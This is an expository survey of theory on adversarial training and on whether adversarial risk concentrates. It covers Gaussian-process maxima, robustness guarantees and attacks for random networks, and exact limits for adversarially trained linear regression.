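# Does the adversarial risk of trained models concentrate? Gaussian-process and concentration arguments about adversarial training

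## Adversarial risk, adversarial training and three meanings of "concentration"

Adversarial training fits a machine learning model so that small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs do less damage. Ordinary training minimizes the model's average loss on a set of examples. Adversarial training moves each example to the nearby point where the loss is highest and minimizes the average loss on the moved examples. Much of the interest in the method comes from image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a network mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly.

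How well such a model does under attack on new inputs depends partly on chance, because its parameters depend on the training sample and on any random weights in the network. Many quantities built from thousands of random pieces barely vary from one draw to the next, and are said to concentrate. Much of the work on whether the error under attack concentrates uses Gaussian processes, which are random functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. Separate research, which uses "concentration" in a different sense, examines whether inputs with very many coordinates always have a damaging input close by, whatever the model.

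### Risk under attack

Let x be an input, a list of d numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and let y be the target that a model f with parameters θ should predict from it. A loss ℓ measures the size of the mistake. The ordinary risk is the expected loss on a fresh pair (x, y). Now let an attacker who knows the model add a vector δ to the input, with ‖δ‖ at most ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the adversarial risk is

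AR(θ) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ].

The maximum is inside the expectation, so the attacker picks a new δ for every input. What the budget ε means depends on the norm. Under the Euclidean norm, ε limits the length of the change, while under the maximum norm it limits the change to each coordinate. For an input with 10,000 coordinates, a limit of 0.1 per coordinate allows a change with a Euclidean length of up to 10.

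Ordinary risk can hide serious failures. A system that fails on one input in a million looks safe on average, but if every ordinary input has one of these failures within reach, an attacker who can find it can make the system fail every time. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), argues for worst-case research because average-case arguments give little assurance when an attacker can force a model into rare but unsafe states, and because a single error in medicine or automated AI research could do substantial harm. The agenda covers a wider range of attacks than perturbations within a ball of radius ε, including poisoned training data and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. It lists as an open question whether a perturbation model can describe prompt injection.

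### Training against the attacker

Nobody can compute the adversarial risk during training, because the distribution of the data is unknown. Robust empirical risk minimisation puts the average over n training examples in its place:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ),

and the trained parameters θ̂ are those that minimise L. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out this min-max problem as a common framework for attacks and defences. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. For a deep network neither half has an exact solution in practice. Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner one by projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and pulls the input back whenever it leaves the allowed set. One consequence is easy to forget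 when reading experimental results. An attack that stops short of the true maximum underestimates the worst-case loss, so a measured figure for a real network can look better than the truth.

The robust generalisation gap is the adversarial risk minus the worst-case loss on the training sample:

Gap(θ) = AR(θ) − L(θ).

More, Das and colleagues (2026) use this definition with squared loss in *Does Order Matter*. The gap can be very large. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), a wide residual network fitted the whole training set of CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour images, even against an attacker. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% with one. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) also describes the gap as significantly larger under attack than in ordinary training. A small gap does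 not guarantee a good model, though. A model that always predicts zero has almost no gap, since the attacker cannot change its output, but its risk may still be high.

### The linear model, worked out

For a linear model f(x) = θᵀx with squared loss and a Euclidean budget, the attack has an exact solution. Write r = y − θᵀx for the misfit before the attack. Adding δ to the input turns the misfit into r − θᵀδ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, θᵀδ can take any value between −ε‖θ‖ and ε‖θ‖ and no others. The attacker therefore spends the whole budget along the direction of θ, with the sign that pushes the prediction further from the target, and the worst-case loss is

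(|y − θᵀx| + ε‖θ‖)².

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, start their analysis from this formula, which replaces a search over d coordinates with the addition of one number. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, uses the same reduction for other losses that depend on the input through θᵀx, including logistic loss. Measuring the budget in another norm changes only the last term. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, show that the dual norm of θ then replaces ‖θ‖. The dual norm is the largest value of |θᵀx| over inputs x of norm at most 1. When the budget limits each coordinate, it is the sum of the absolute values of the parameters. For example, 100 parameters of 0.05 each have a Euclidean norm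 of 0.5 and absolute values that sum to 5, so a budget of 0.1 per coordinate has the same effect as a Euclidean budget of 1.

To get from the loss on one input to the adversarial risk, expand the square and take expectations:

AR(θ) = E[r²] + 2ε‖θ‖·E|r| + ε²‖θ‖².

Suppose that the inputs are Gaussian with independent standard coordinates, and that y = θ₀ᵀx + w, where θ₀ holds the true parameters and w is independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². Then r is Gaussian with mean zero and variance M² = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖², which is also the ordinary risk. The mean absolute value of such a variable is M·√(2/π), and so

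AR(θ) = M² + ε²‖θ‖² + 2√(2/π)·ε·M·‖θ‖.

Javanmard and colleagues state the same result with every risk divided by the number of parameters, which keeps the risks finite in the limit they study.

If M = 1, ‖θ‖ = 0.5 and ε = 1, the three terms are 1, 0.25 and about 0.80, so the adversarial risk is about 2.05, compared with an ordinary risk of 1. Most of the increase comes from the cross term, which arises because the attack adds to the model's existing error. This term is proportional to ε, so even a small budget of ε = 0.1 raises the risk to about 1.08. Random noise is far less harmful, since a perturbation of length 1 in a random direction would add only 0.25/d to the risk, or 0.0025 when d = 100.

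Under an attack this strong, a more accurate model can have a higher adversarial risk than a less accurate one. If σ = 1 and the model has found the true parameters exactly, with ‖θ₀‖ = 0.5, then M = 1 and the adversarial risk is the 2.05 just computed. A model that always predicts zero has a worse ordinary risk, 1.25, but its adversarial risk is also 1.25 because no attack can change its predictions.

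### Large random systems

A linear model has one parameter per input coordinate, so nobody can vary the size of the model while holding the dimension of the data fixed. The random features model removes this tie. It is a two-layer network,

f(x) = Σ θₗ·s(wₗᵀx), summed over l = 1, …, N,

in which the first-layer weights wₗ are random and stay fixed, s is a nonlinear function, and training adjusts only the N second-layer weights θₗ. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, draw each wₗ uniformly from the unit sphere and take s(z) = max(z, 0) − 1/√(2π), where the subtracted constant makes the features average to zero on Gaussian inputs.

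Theorists usually study this model in the proportional regime, where the sample size n, the input dimension d and the number of parameters N all grow while N/d and n/d approach fixed positive numbers. For example, a system with d = 100, n = 300 and N = 600 and a larger one with d = 10,000, n = 30,000 and N = 60,000 belong to the same sequence, because both have N/d = 6, n/d = 3 and an overparametrisation ratio N/n of 2. If only n grew, sampling error would vanish, and so would the gap that the theory is meant to explain. In the proportional regime the data never become plentiful relative to the model, which is closer to how people use large networks.

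Hassani and Javanmard prove that the adversarial risk of the trained random features model converges in probability, over both the training data and the random first layer, to a fixed number a, its deterministic limit. In symbols, for every tolerance t > 0,

P(|AR(θ̂) − a| > t) → 0 as d → ∞.

This guarantees that the chance of a miss eventually becomes small as the dimension d grows, but leaves open whether that takes a hundred dimensions or a trillion. A bound with a rate would give that information. For example, if the chance of missing the limit by more than t were at most 2·exp(−d·t²), the chance of a miss larger than 0.1 would be below one in 10,000 at d = 1,000, while the same bound would be nearly useless at d = 100. Rates can also be too slow to help. One step in Hassani and Javanmard's proof replaces the exact worst-case misfit with a simpler expression, with an error of order log(d)/d^(1/6).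 Ignoring the unknown constant factor, this is about 2.1 at d = 100 and still about 1.4 at d = 1,000,000.

Some results are stronger than convergence in probability. Sabelli follows the adversarial risk step by step through training by stochastic gradient descent and proves that it stays close to a deterministic curve "with overwhelming probability", meaning that the chance of failure shrinks faster than any power of 1/d. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove central limit theorems, which also give the distribution of the remaining fluctuations. However, their theorems concern a different random quantity, the lowest worst-case loss that any classifier at all could reach on the sample, and they keep the input dimension fixed.

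### One word, three claims

The adversarial risk concentrates if training the same model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size, gives values of AR(θ̂) that lie close together, and closer still in larger systems. In the formula for the linear model, the risk depends on the trained parameters only through M and ‖θ̂‖, so if those two numbers concentrate, the risk does too. Concentration would imply that a formula can predict how well or badly a large model generalises under attack.

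The maximum of a random function over a ball can also concentrate, even without training. Let g be a vector of d independent Gaussian weights, each with variance 1/d, and consider the function gᵀx near a fixed input. An attacker with budget ε can increase its value by at most ε‖g‖. At d = 10,000 the norm ‖g‖ typically differs from 1 by less than one per cent, so the attacker's gain is almost the same for every draw of the weights. This would imply that the damage from the best attack on a network with random weights is predictable, but the argument applies to robust generalisation only if it still holds after training, which makes the weights depend on the data. Mądry and colleagues reported a similar-sounding result in which the randomness came from the attack's starting point. With the network and image fixed, they started their attack from 100,000 random points around the image, and the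 final losses clustered tightly.

Concentration of measure, by contrast, is a property of the input distribution. It holds when every set of non-negligible probability has a small neighbourhood that contains almost all the probability. For example, standard Gaussian inputs in 10,000 dimensions have a typical length of 100. If a classifier errs on 1% of them, at least 99% of all inputs lie within distance 4.7 of an error. This is true even when the errors fill a half-space, the shape whose neighbourhood grows most slowly (a fact known as Gaussian isoperimetry). Such concentration would imply that no classifier with a non-negligible error rate can generalise robustly once the budget passes a small fraction of the input's length. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, asks whether real data have enough low-dimensional or semantic structure to be an exception.

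Gaussian linear regression shows that one of these claims can hold without the others. Its inputs fully exhibit concentration of measure, but the formula for the adversarial risk does not depend on the dimension once M and ‖θ‖ are given. Javanmard and colleagues explain that a classifier's error can approach 1 as the dimension grows because a prediction flips from right to wrong at a boundary, whereas regression loss changes smoothly as the input moves.

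Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) use "concentration" in a fourth sense in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They call a distribution concentrated when a set of exponentially small volume, at most C·exp(−dε) for some constant C, holds at least 1 − δ of the probability. Localisation is a clearer name for this. They prove that if some classifier has error at most δ under attacks with a Euclidean budget of ε, then the inputs of at least one class must be localised in this sense. Robustness therefore requires localised data, whereas concentration of measure makes robustness harder to achieve.

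## Theorems on untrained networks: the worst-case input as the maximum of a Gaussian process

Before training, a network's weights are independent random numbers, which makes its worst-case behaviour much easier to analyse. Take the two-layer network of the random features model, f(x) = Σ θₗ·s(wₗᵀx), and let the second-layer weights θₗ be random too: independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1/N, where N is the number of hidden units. Hold the first layer fixed for a moment. The outputs at any finite list of inputs are then weighted sums of the same Gaussian numbers, so they are jointly Gaussian, and the covariance between the outputs at x and x′ is

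(1/N) · Σ s(wₗᵀx)·s(wₗᵀx′).

This is an average over N independent units, so as N grows it converges to a fixed number K(x, x′), called the kernel, which does not depend on the draw of the first layer. In the limit of infinite width, the network is therefore a Gaussian process with covariance K. Similar arguments, applied layer by layer, extend this result to deep networks with convolutions, skip connections and pooling.

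An attacker who wants to flip the sign of f at x looks for the perturbation δ, within a ball of allowed perturbations, that moves the output furthest toward the opposite sign. The change f(x) − f(x + δ) is itself a Gaussian process indexed by δ, and the largest change the attacker can cause is the maximum of this process over the ball.

### The size and the spread of the maximum

The simplest case is again a random linear function, f(x) = wᵀx, where w is a standard Gaussian vector in 100 dimensions and the perturbation δ has Euclidean norm at most ε = 1. Along one unit direction fixed in advance, the change wᵀδ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest change over all allowed δ is ‖w‖, which is much larger and varies little relative to its size, with mean about 9.97 and standard deviation about 0.71.

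The Borell–TIS inequality extends the second half of that observation to Gaussian processes in general. If φ has mean zero everywhere and a finite maximum over the attacker's set, then for every t > 0

P( max φ ≥ E[max φ] + t ) ≤ exp(−t²/(2σ²)),

where σ² is the largest variance of φ at any single point. The same bound holds for falling short of the mean by t. Neither the dimension nor the number of candidate inputs appears in it. In the linear example wᵀδ has variance ‖δ‖², so σ = 1 in every dimension, and ‖w‖ exceeds its mean by 3 or more with probability at most 1.1%.

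Borell–TIS leaves open how large E[max φ] is. Dudley's entropy integral gives an upper bound. Define the distance between two points as the standard deviation of φ(x) − φ(x′), and let C(η) be the smallest number of balls of radius η, in that distance, that cover the attacker's set. Then, with the constant that De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, use,

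E[max φ] ≤ 8√2 · ∫ √(ln C(η)) dη, over η from 0 to ∞.

The proof approximates the set by finer and finer grids of points and bounds the largest step from each grid to the next. The largest of k Gaussian steps is typically no more than √(2 ln k) standard deviations, which is why the bound contains the square root of a logarithm.

Of the two results, Dudley's can be badly loose. For the unit ball in 100 dimensions, with the standard estimate C(η) ≤ (1 + 2/η)^100, it gives about 153, while the true mean is 9.97. Both numbers scale as √d, so the bound grows correctly with dimension in this case, but it doesn't always. Lecture notes from the University of Washington show that it fails to do so for the probability simplex, the set of vectors in n dimensions with non-negative coordinates that sum to 1. A linear function on the simplex is largest at a corner, so the maximum of gᵀx for a standard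 Gaussian g is the largest of n Gaussian numbers, which is of order √(log n). Dudley's integral gives (log n)^(3/2), because about log n different scales each contribute √(log n).

Dudley's integral can also give the wrong order for sets other than the simplex. *Chaining, Interpolation, and Convexity* (2015) gives ellipsoids as the classical example, and *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* (2024) remarks that such cases cannot be dismissed as exotic. Michel Talagrand's generic chaining, a finer method, adds up the steps for each point and then takes the maximum over points, whereas Dudley's integral adds up the worst step at every scale. Generic chaining gives the right order for every Gaussian process, but it is harder to compute, and most of the work on adversarial examples uses Dudley's integral.

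### Bounds for Bayesian models

Gaussian processes are also used as models. Bayesian inference takes a Gaussian process as a prior over functions and conditions it on the training data. For squared-error regression, the resulting posterior is also a Gaussian process, with an explicit mean and covariance. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, bound the probability that a function drawn from this posterior has an adversarial example near a given test input.

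They have to treat the neighbourhood as a whole because each point can be likely to be safe even when all of them together are not. In their illustration, ten independent points that are each safe with probability 0.85 are all safe with probability only 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.197. A real neighbourhood has infinitely many points, but the outputs at nearby points are strongly correlated, and Dudley's integral accounts for this correlation.

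Let z be the posterior process, x* the test input and T a cube around it. The event to rule out is that some x′ in T has an output more than t below z(x*). From t, Cardelli and colleagues subtract the largest drop in the posterior mean over T, and then Dudley's bound on the random part. If the remainder r is positive, Borell–TIS gives

P(some x′ in T has z(x*) − z(x′) > t) ≤ exp(−r²/(2v)),

where v is the largest variance of z(x*) − z(x′) over T. If r is negative there is no bound at all, and a loose Dudley term can cause that by itself. Cardelli and colleagues call their bounds tight, but they prove no matching lower bound. They do compare the bound with simulation on a two-dimensional regression problem, where they drew 10,000 functions and evaluated each at 2,025 points. The two agreed better around an input where the posterior variance was low than around one where it was high. For images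 such a check is infeasible, since a fine grid over a high-dimensional neighbourhood has too many points. There they computed the bound alone, for patches of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. When they raised the allowed change per pixel from 0.05 to 0.15, the bound almost doubled for some patches and barely moved for others.

The method does not carry over to classification, where the data are labels and the posterior is no longer Gaussian. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2020) use a Gaussian approximation to the posterior and study the minimum and maximum predicted class probability over T. This probability is already averaged over the posterior, so its maximum is not random. Their algorithm computes upper and lower bounds on the minimum and maximum, splitting T into smaller regions until the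 bounds agree to within a chosen tolerance, which provably takes finitely many steps. The guarantee is stronger than a probabilistic one but covers only one trained model and one input at a time, so it does not show whether robustness concentrates across training samples.

Maeshima and Otsuka (2024), in *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples*, look for something simpler to compute. Their classifier draws a value from a Gaussian-process regression and outputs its sign. They bound the chance that an attacked input gets the wrong sign, using only the kernel and the nearest training point with the opposite label. They assume that the rest of the training data hardly change the prediction. On pairs of ImageNet classes, they moved each image a distance of 10 towards its nearest neighbour in the other class (the mean distance to that neighbour was about 90). The bound failed for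 some images when they computed it as if the other data had no effect. The bound also holds only for each attacked input separately, so it covers an attacker who chooses an input before the random draw. The ten-point illustration shows how much weaker this is than a bound on the worst input in a neighbourhood.

### A guarantee for random deep networks

De Palma and colleagues apply the same two inequalities to deep networks with random weights, in the limit of infinite width. They measure the attack in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates. For a fully connected network with rectified linear (ReLU) activations, s(z) = max(z, 0), and any fixed input x₀ with d coordinates, the sign of the output is constant on the ℓ1 ball of radius

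r = α·√π·‖x₀‖ / (12√(ln 4d) + 8·ln d·√(ln 2d) + 2√π)

around x₀, except with probability at most α over the draw of the weights. For convolutional networks the radius shrinks by a further factor that depends on how much the network has pooled the image before its last layers.

The proof conditions on the output at x₀ being some c > 0. Each nearby output is then the sum of a mean close to c and a random fluctuation, and the sign can flip only where the fluctuation exceeds the mean. Dudley's integral bounds the expected maximum of the fluctuation, Borell–TIS bounds how far the maximum is likely to exceed that expectation, and averaging over c gives the result. The failure probability is proportional to the radius because networks mostly fail when c is near zero, and a Gaussian variable lies within a small distance of zero with probability proportional to that distance.

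If the coordinates of x₀ are of order 1, then ‖x₀‖ is of order √d, and the guaranteed ℓ1 distance is also of order √d up to logarithms. The ℓ1 norm of the input grows faster, since it is of order d. Standard inequalities between norms give the other rows of this table.

| Norm | Length of the input | Guaranteed distance, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (sum of changes) | d | √d |
| Euclidean | √d | 1 |
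| Maximum (largest change) | 1 | 1/√d |

In every norm, the guarantee covers perturbations up to a fraction 1/√d of the input's length. De Palma and colleagues tested this scaling by attacking 200 random, untrained residual networks for each input dimension, with ten random inputs per network. The median distance to the nearest adversarial example they found followed the predicted powers of d for d above about 100.

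For a CIFAR10 image, which has d = 3,072 coordinates, the formula gives r ≈ 0.02 if each coordinate is about 1 in size and α = 0.05, even though √d ≈ 55. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that the prefactor is not sharp, and attribute this to Dudley's integral and their estimate of the covering numbers. The ℓ1 ball is closely related to the simplex, for which Dudley's integral gives the wrong order.

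Their result for a direction chosen without looking at the weights is much stronger. With probability at least 1 − α, an input can move απ/(2 + π) times its own length along such a direction without changing the sign of the network's output. For α = 0.05, that distance is 3% of the input's length, regardless of the input dimension.

### One step along the gradient

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, prove a result in the opposite direction. They take a fixed input of length √d and a two-layer network whose first-layer weights have variance 1/d and whose second-layer weights have variance 1/N, so that the output is of order 1. The attack is a single step

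x′ = x − S·sign(f(x))·∇f(x),

which moves against the gradient if the output is positive and along it if the output is negative. As d and N grow, the step can be chosen so that ‖x′ − x‖/‖x‖ tends to zero while the probability that the sign flips tends to one.

The gradient has a length of order 1, far below √d. If the network were linear along the step, the output would move towards zero by S·‖∇f(x)‖², which is also of order 1 and therefore enough to cross zero. The hard part is proving that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, because the direction of the step depends on the same random weights as the function. Montanari and Wu handle this dependence by conditioning. The activations at x depend on the first-layer matrix only through its product with x, so they can treat the part of the matrix orthogonal to x as an independent Gaussian matrix.

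For ReLU networks, the probability that a step of Euclidean length ℓ flips the sign tends to P(|Z| < ℓ), where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. A step of length 1.96 thus succeeds on about 95% of wide random networks. With 10,000 coordinates, the input has length 100, so this step is about 2% of the input's length. For the success probability to tend to one, the step length must grow without limit as d increases, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

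The conditions are mild. The width must tend to infinity, but it can do so at any rate. The activation must be continuous, not constant, and differentiable almost everywhere. Its derivative must be continuous almost everywhere and grow no faster than a polynomial. Earlier proofs for two-layer ReLU networks needed a width of at most exp(d^0.24), which left open whether extremely wide networks might be safer. The new result shows that they are not, and it also applies to the limiting Gaussian processes. For activations with bounded slope, Montanari and Wu also give a rate, with terms of order d^(−1/4) and N^(−1/4) in the failure probability. At d = 10,000 the first term is 0.1 before any constant factor, so the theorem is informative only for very large systems.

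The multi-layer theorem is limited mainly by depth. It holds for a fixed number of layers, and its bound on the step size gets worse when the depth is exponential in d. Some random networks of that depth have nearly constant output, so a gradient step cannot flip the output's sign. For convolutional networks, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that a single gradient step finds adversarial examples at a Euclidean distance of order ‖x‖/√d, which is essentially the nearest possible.

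### Why the guarantee and the attack are both true

The theorem that random networks resist small perturbations is compatible with the theorem that small perturbations defeat them, as stating both in the same norm shows. In Euclidean distance, the nearest sign change is at least a constant distance away, up to logarithmic factors, and the attack reaches a sign change at a constant distance, or slightly farther if it is to succeed almost always. Both distances are about 1/√d of the input's norm. De Palma and colleagues emphasise that this fraction is as large as one could hope for, while Montanari and Wu emphasise that it tends to zero.

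The two constants are far apart. For a ReLU network with 3,072 inputs and a failure probability of 5%, the guarantee converts to a Euclidean distance of about 0.0004. By the limiting formula above, a gradient step of length 0.063, about 160 times longer, flips the sign in 5% of networks. The exponent of d is settled, but the guarantee is far too weak to certify any particular network. Some of the looseness comes from Dudley's integral and some from passing through the ℓ1 norm.

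Work on Lipschitz constants narrows the gap in one important case. The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest change in output per unit change in input, taken over the whole input space. Dividing |f(x)| by it gives a distance within which no attack can flip the sign at x. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, study random ReLU networks with L hidden layers, scaled so that the output at an input of length √d is itself of order √d. For networks without biases that are wide enough (the width must exceed a constant times d·L⁶·ln(eL)), the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is of order

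√(d · ln(eL))

with high probability. Dudley's integral gives the upper bound. The lower bound comes from Sudakov minoration, a companion inequality which shows that a Gaussian process with many well-separated points must have a large maximum. The two bounds match up to an absolute constant, so the estimate is tight, and the slow growth with depth is real and no artefact of the proof. It follows that an input with an output of typical size is at least a constant divided by √(ln(eL)) away from any sign change, with none of the logarithms of d in the earlier guarantee.

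For attacks that limit the change to each coordinate, the Lipschitz constant is of order d·√(ln(eL)), and dividing √d by it recovers the 1/√d in the last row of the table. But in the ℓ1 norm the method certifies only a constant distance, while the guarantee for a fixed input was of order √d. This is because the Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest point in the input space, which in the ℓ1 norm is much steeper than a typical point.

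With biases, the lower bound still holds, but for common bias distributions, such as Gaussian ones, the upper bound has √L + √(ln N) in place of √(ln(eL)), so the two bounds no longer fully match. It is an open question whether biases make the steepest point steeper.

### What training changes

None of these theorems gives the adversarial risk of a trained network. Even for random networks, the distance the attacker can move the output concentrates, but whether the attack succeeds still depends on the draw of the weights, because the output f(x) before the attack has a Gaussian spread that does not shrink as the network gets wider. A gradient step of length 1 flips the sign of the output in about 68% of wide ReLU networks.

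Training removes the independence that the proofs rely on. De Palma and colleagues extend their guarantee to networks trained by Bayesian inference, but only if the true labels come from a random network of the same kind. Averaged over such labels, a draw from the posterior has the same distribution as a draw from the prior, so the theorem applies unchanged. They conjecture that the guarantee also extends to ordinary gradient training, but expect this to require labels that look typical of a randomly initialized network. In their experiments, ordinary training on CIFAR10 reduced the distance to the nearest adversarial example by a factor of about three, while on MNIST the distance for training and test images hardly changed. Dirksen and colleagues leave trained ReLU networks to future work. There are results for trained networks of infinite width, but they depend on the weights staying close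 to their random starting values.

Adversarial training is even further from this setting. The Borell–TIS and Dudley inequalities are not enough for its min-max problem, and the exact theory of linear models uses Gordon's comparison inequality instead.

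## Theorems on trained linear models: exact limits from Gaussian comparison

For linear models with Gaussian inputs, a comparison theorem avoids the difficulty that the trained parameters depend on the training data. It replaces the matrix of training inputs with two random vectors, which gives an easier minimisation problem. The minimiser of this problem has the same length as the trained parameters and is the same distance from the true parameters. In regression, those two numbers determine the adversarial risk.

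### Gordon's inequality and the convex Gaussian min-max theorem

Let X be an n × d matrix of independent standard Gaussian entries, and let g and h be independent standard Gaussian vectors with n and d coordinates. The primary problem is

Φ = min over θ, max over u of [ uᵀXθ + ψ(θ, u) ],

and the auxiliary problem is

φ = min over θ, max over u of [ ‖θ‖·gᵀu + ‖u‖·hᵀθ + ψ(θ, u) ].

In both problems θ and u range over the same closed and bounded sets, and ψ is the same continuous function. Gordon's inequality, which Yehoram Gordon proved in the 1980s, controls the lower tail. In the form that this literature uses, for every number c,

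P(Φ < c) ≤ 2·P(φ ≤ c).

The factor of two comes from a term added to the primary problem so that Gordon's comparison applies. The comparison requires the two random functions to have equal variance at every point, but uᵀXθ has variance ‖u‖²‖θ‖² and its replacement has twice that. Adding z·‖u‖·‖θ‖, where z is an independent standard Gaussian, makes the variances equal. Half the time z is negative, and then the extra term can only lower the optimal value. The original optimal value Φ therefore falls below c at most twice as often as the modified one. The modified optimal value falls below c no more often than that of the auxiliary problem, because the modified problem's values at different θ are more strongly correlated, and a minimum over strongly correlated values tends to be higher.

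None of this uses convexity. The matching bound on the upper tail,

P(Φ > c) ≤ 2·P(φ ≥ c),

holds if the two sets are also convex and ψ is convex in θ and concave in u. These conditions allow the minimum and maximum in the primary problem to change places, after which Gordon's inequality applies to −Φ. The auxiliary problem need not be convex itself, because a max-min never exceeds the corresponding min-max, and that is the direction the proof needs. The two bounds together form the convex Gaussian min-max theorem (CGMT). If φ concentrates around some number, Φ concentrates around the same number.

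The lower bound applies to the smallest singular value of X, which is the minimum of ‖Xθ‖ over unit vectors θ. This minimum is a primary problem with ψ = 0 in which u also ranges over unit vectors, and its auxiliary value is ‖g‖ − ‖h‖. For n = 400 and d = 100, this difference has mean 10 and standard deviation 1, so the smallest singular value is below 7 with probability at most about 0.3%. The CGMT gives no upper bound here because the unit sphere is not convex.

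In machine learning we need to know about the minimiser as well as the minimum, and the lower bound helps here because it does not require convexity. Suppose the auxiliary minimiser has length close to some number b, and we restrict both problems to vectors whose length differs from b by more than a small amount. The restricted set is not convex, but the lower bound still shows that the primary problem's minimum over this set exceeds the limiting optimum by a fixed margin. The upper bound, applied to the unrestricted problem, shows that the unrestricted primary minimum does not exceed the limiting optimum by that margin. The primary minimiser must therefore also have length close to b.

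### Adversarially trained regression, step by step

Javanmard and colleagues applied the theorem to their Gaussian regression model in the proportional regime, with targets y = θ₀ᵀx + w and a Euclidean budget ε. They let the noise variance σ² and ‖θ₀‖² grow with d and rescaled the risk to match. Keeping σ and ‖θ₀‖ fixed is equivalent, because rescaling the targets rescales the trained parameters, and it shortens the formulas.

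The first step removes the inner maximum and requires no probability. The best attack has the closed form already given, so training minimises the average of (|vᵢ| + ε‖θ‖)², where vᵢ is the misfit on example i before the attack. This average is convex in θ.

The data matrix still sits inside an absolute value. To free it, treat the misfits v as variables in their own right, tie them to θ through the constraint v = w − X(θ − θ₀), and enforce the constraint with a multiplier u. The problem becomes

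min over θ and v, max over u of [ uᵀX(θ − θ₀) + uᵀ(v − w) + (1/n)·Σ (|vᵢ| + ε‖θ‖)² ],

in which X appears only in a term of the required form. The theorem also needs bounded sets. The loss at θ is at least ε²‖θ‖², while at θ = 0 it is the average of the yᵢ², which settles near σ² + ‖θ₀‖² by the law of large numbers. The minimiser therefore cannot be longer than about √(σ² + ‖θ₀‖²)/ε. Without an attacker this argument fails, and the theorem then requires n > d.

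The CGMT replaces uᵀX(θ − θ₀) with ‖θ − θ₀‖·gᵀu + ‖u‖·hᵀ(θ − θ₀). The only probabilistic part of this step is the pair of tail bounds.

Reducing the auxiliary problem to a few scalars takes most of the work. Maximising over the direction and length of u leaves the constraint

‖v − r‖ ≤ −hᵀ(θ − θ₀), with r = w − ‖θ − θ₀‖·g.

The entries of r are independent Gaussians with variance M² = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖², which is exactly the distribution of the misfit on fresh data. Now write θ as c·θ₀ plus a part of length s orthogonal to θ₀. The vector h has length close to √d, and its component along θ₀ is negligible by comparison, so the right-hand side of the constraint can reach about s·√d and no more. Averages over the n entries of r converge to expectations by the law of large numbers. In the limit, training chooses c and s to minimise

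E(|v| + ε‖θ‖)², subject to E(v − r)² ≤ (d/n)·s²,

where v may depend on r in any way that respects the constraint.

This last problem shows overfitting. The misfits would look like r on new data, but training pulls them towards zero. How far it can pull them depends on s, the length of the useless part of the parameters. Increasing s also increases both M and ‖θ‖. When ε = 0, the solution is c = 1 and s² = σ²/(n/d − 1), which is the textbook error of least squares.

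Javanmard and colleagues keep more variables, ending with five scalars, so that the problem is convex in the two they minimise over and concave in the three they maximise over. They use the concentration of Lipschitz functions to control the length of a sum such as a multiple of h plus θ₀. If a function of independent standard Gaussians changes by at most L per unit of distance, it stays within t of its mean except with probability at most 2·exp(−t²/(2L²)).

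The steps so far show that the random objective converges at each fixed choice of the scalars. This does not guarantee that its minimiser converges, because the largest deviation could occur at different points for different samples. Convexity solves this problem, since convex functions that converge at every point also converge uniformly on closed, bounded sets. The limiting problem has a unique solution for the distance ‖θ − θ₀‖, so the distance for the trained parameters θ̂ converges to it. A similar argument gives the limit of ‖θ̂‖. Substituting both limits into the formula for the adversarial risk gives its deterministic limit, though the theorem does not give a rate of convergence.

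### What the regression formula predicts

In the next table, σ = ‖θ₀‖ = 1 and every model is tested against a budget of 0.5. The first two rows come from solving the limiting equations at two samples per dimension. The last two show what is possible with unlimited data.

| Parameters | n/d | Ordinary risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 2 | 2.00 | 4.10 |
| Adversarial training, budget 0.5 | 2 | 1.42 | 2.31 |
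| The true parameters | ∞ | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| Lowest possible adversarial risk | ∞ | 1.23 | 1.76 |

The robust generalisation gap also has a limit. At two samples per dimension it is 0.96 for adversarial training and 2.30 for least squares. Adversarial training improves both risks here because the penalty on ‖θ‖ also suppresses the noise that least squares fits.

With unlimited data there is no noise left to suppress, and the two risks conflict. Javanmard and colleagues prove that every optimal compromise between them is θ₀ scaled down. In the last row of the table, the scaling factor is about 0.52. They also prove that adversarial training, with a suitably chosen training budget, reaches any of these compromises as n/d tends to infinity. Between the extremes, adversarial training lowers ordinary risk less as data accumulate. At ten samples per dimension, the predicted ordinary risk is almost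 flat for small budgets and then rises as the budget grows.

The formula also reproduces double descent, in which the ordinary risk rises to a peak as d/n grows and then falls. The peak lies near d = n for small training budgets and moves to higher d/n as the budget grows.

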